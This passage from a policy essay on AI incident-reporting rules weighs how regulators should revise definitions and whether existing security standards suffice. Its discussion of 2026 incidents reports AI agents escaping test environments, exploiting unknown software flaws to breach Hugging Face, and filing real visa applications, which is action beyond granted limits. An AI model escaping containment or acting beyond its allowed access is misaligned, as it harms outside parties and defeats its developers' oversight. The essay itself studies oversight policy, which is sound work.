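Reviews can also push guidance in the opposite direction, depending on who is in power. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and want new rules after the agents' hacks. Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws. Avoiding reviews would not protect a good definition, since politicians can change or repeal it without a review.

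Companies can influence a revision by hyping their models, which is less obvious than asking for a narrower duty. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the main lesson of the Hugging Face breach is that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. A regulator impressed by a model's claimed abilities might write a form with ten questions about them and none about who configured the test network. The form could be long and demanding and still miss the developer's mistake.

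#### Published reasons

An agency should have to explain what it expects to lose by narrowing a definition. The most useful way to do this would be to apply the draft definition to the previous year's reports. If the draft would have excluded 60 of 130 reports, for example, the agency would publish that number, the types of incident involved, and whether any of the 60 had led to an investigation or a fix.

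An agency could also apply the draft to a standard set of known cases, including the compromise inside OpenAI on 5 July, the visa applications and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. Outsiders could easily check the result. Companies would find it harder to present a large exclusion as a technical correction, and the agency could use the result to justify dropping reports that really are trivial.

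#### Open comment

Comments help only if some come from outside the companies that have to report. When the OECD developed its framework, it consulted business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers through separate advisory groups. The framework is voluntary, so companies had less reason to oppose it than they would a binding rule. Still, a regulator could use the same method and directly invite comments from organisations affected by an incident, such as Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police.

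Independent researchers may comment without being invited, as Matias and Zhang did with their memo on New York's regulation. But researchers can't read every notice from every agency, which is another reason to group changes on one date.

#### Independent review

Someone outside the agency should be able to see the full reports, because the public may get only anonymised totals. Dixon and Frase recommend an independent agency to investigate serious AI incidents, modelled partly on the US National Transportation Safety Board. Its investigators would know which reports had been useful and could object publicly if a draft of revised guidance stopped requiring them. They would need their own budget and the right to publish, since METR's study of the July breach shows that a company can limit which questions investigators pursue when it controls their access.

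Agencies should be allowed to narrow a definition after publishing the replay, and should keep collecting simple counts of the excluded events for a year. If those events became more frequent or serious, the agency would find out in time to reverse the change. A stricter safeguard would make it harder to narrow a definition than to widen it. This might prevent some bad decisions, but the form would tend to grow every year, and officials would struggle to get rid of reports they never use.

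### Whether existing security standards are enough

The most fundamental objection is that the incidents of 2026 were ordinary security failures. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened because the companies used faulty test environments, not because the models outsmarted them, and that long-standing cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures. On this view, the same measures would make the world safer whether or not Anthropic's Mythos is as dangerous as the company says.

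OpenAI failed to seal its test environment, and its staff let the evaluation continue after an early alert. Anthropic's model could file real visa applications only because it could reach the live website. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at three developers involved a single outside testing company. Weak containment at that company explains this more simply than three models independently learning to escape.

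The argument is weaker where a model needs access to the outside world. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws, which makes any barrier short of complete isolation less reliable. But a test on a completely isolated network may not show what an agent would do on the real internet. By late August, AI laboratories and security firms were debating whether to run such tests online, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). For agents already in use, isolation is often impossible. Matias and Zhang write that half of the agent tools people had downloaded by early 2026 were designed for unconstrained environments, and that most of those could browse the web or control a computer, for example.

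#### Prevention and reporting

Even if Thallam is completely right about prevention, reporting guidance may still be necessary, because a standard for isolating a test network covers how to build it but not whom to notify when an agent gets out anyway. Thallam doesn't claim otherwise, and he thinks Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting system to help prevent further failures.

Hugging Face detected the July breach on 16 July, according to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, but OpenAI did not say until 21 July that the models involved were its own. By then, Hugging Face had reported a crime, hired forensic specialists and rebuilt parts of its systems. Better isolation could have prevented the attack, but once it had happened, only OpenAI could tell Hugging Face who was responsible.

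According to Matias and Zhang, other developers quickly identified similar incidents after OpenAI's announcement, none of which had previously been discovered or disclosed. Those companies already had access to the security standards, but they didn't look for such incidents until news of another company's failure prompted them to. An earlier report, shared with other developers, might have started that search sooner.

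No single developer could have seen that three of them had used the same testing company. An office that received all their reports could have noticed, if the form had a field for the tester's name. The OECD's 29 criteria cover who developed or deployed the AI system but include no specific question about an outside tester. Adding one would be a small revision with an obvious benefit and would require no new theory of how AI models behave.

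The Republican argument for enforcing existing laws has a similar limit. Those laws may be enough to punish careless security, but Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires developers to report their models' breakouts, so the government may have no reporting duty to enforce.

Thallam's argument is more useful as a reason to keep revisions small. If a standard term such as "unauthorised access" already describes what happened, a new AI term only gives companies something else to learn. NIST, NSA and CISA needed a new term for agents that exceed their limits without hacking anything, but they could leave break-ins by outside attackers to the existing guidance.

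Regulators could also use incident reports to test his claim. Hoefer notes that a collection of them would help the government distinguish new kinds of failure from ones that existing security practice can handle. Regulators could ask on the reporting form which standard safeguard, if any, would have prevented the incident, and whether it was in place. If nearly every report named a missing safeguard, regulators would do better to enforce the old standards than to write new ones. They could learn where the old standards fall short from incidents that happened even though every standard safeguard was working.
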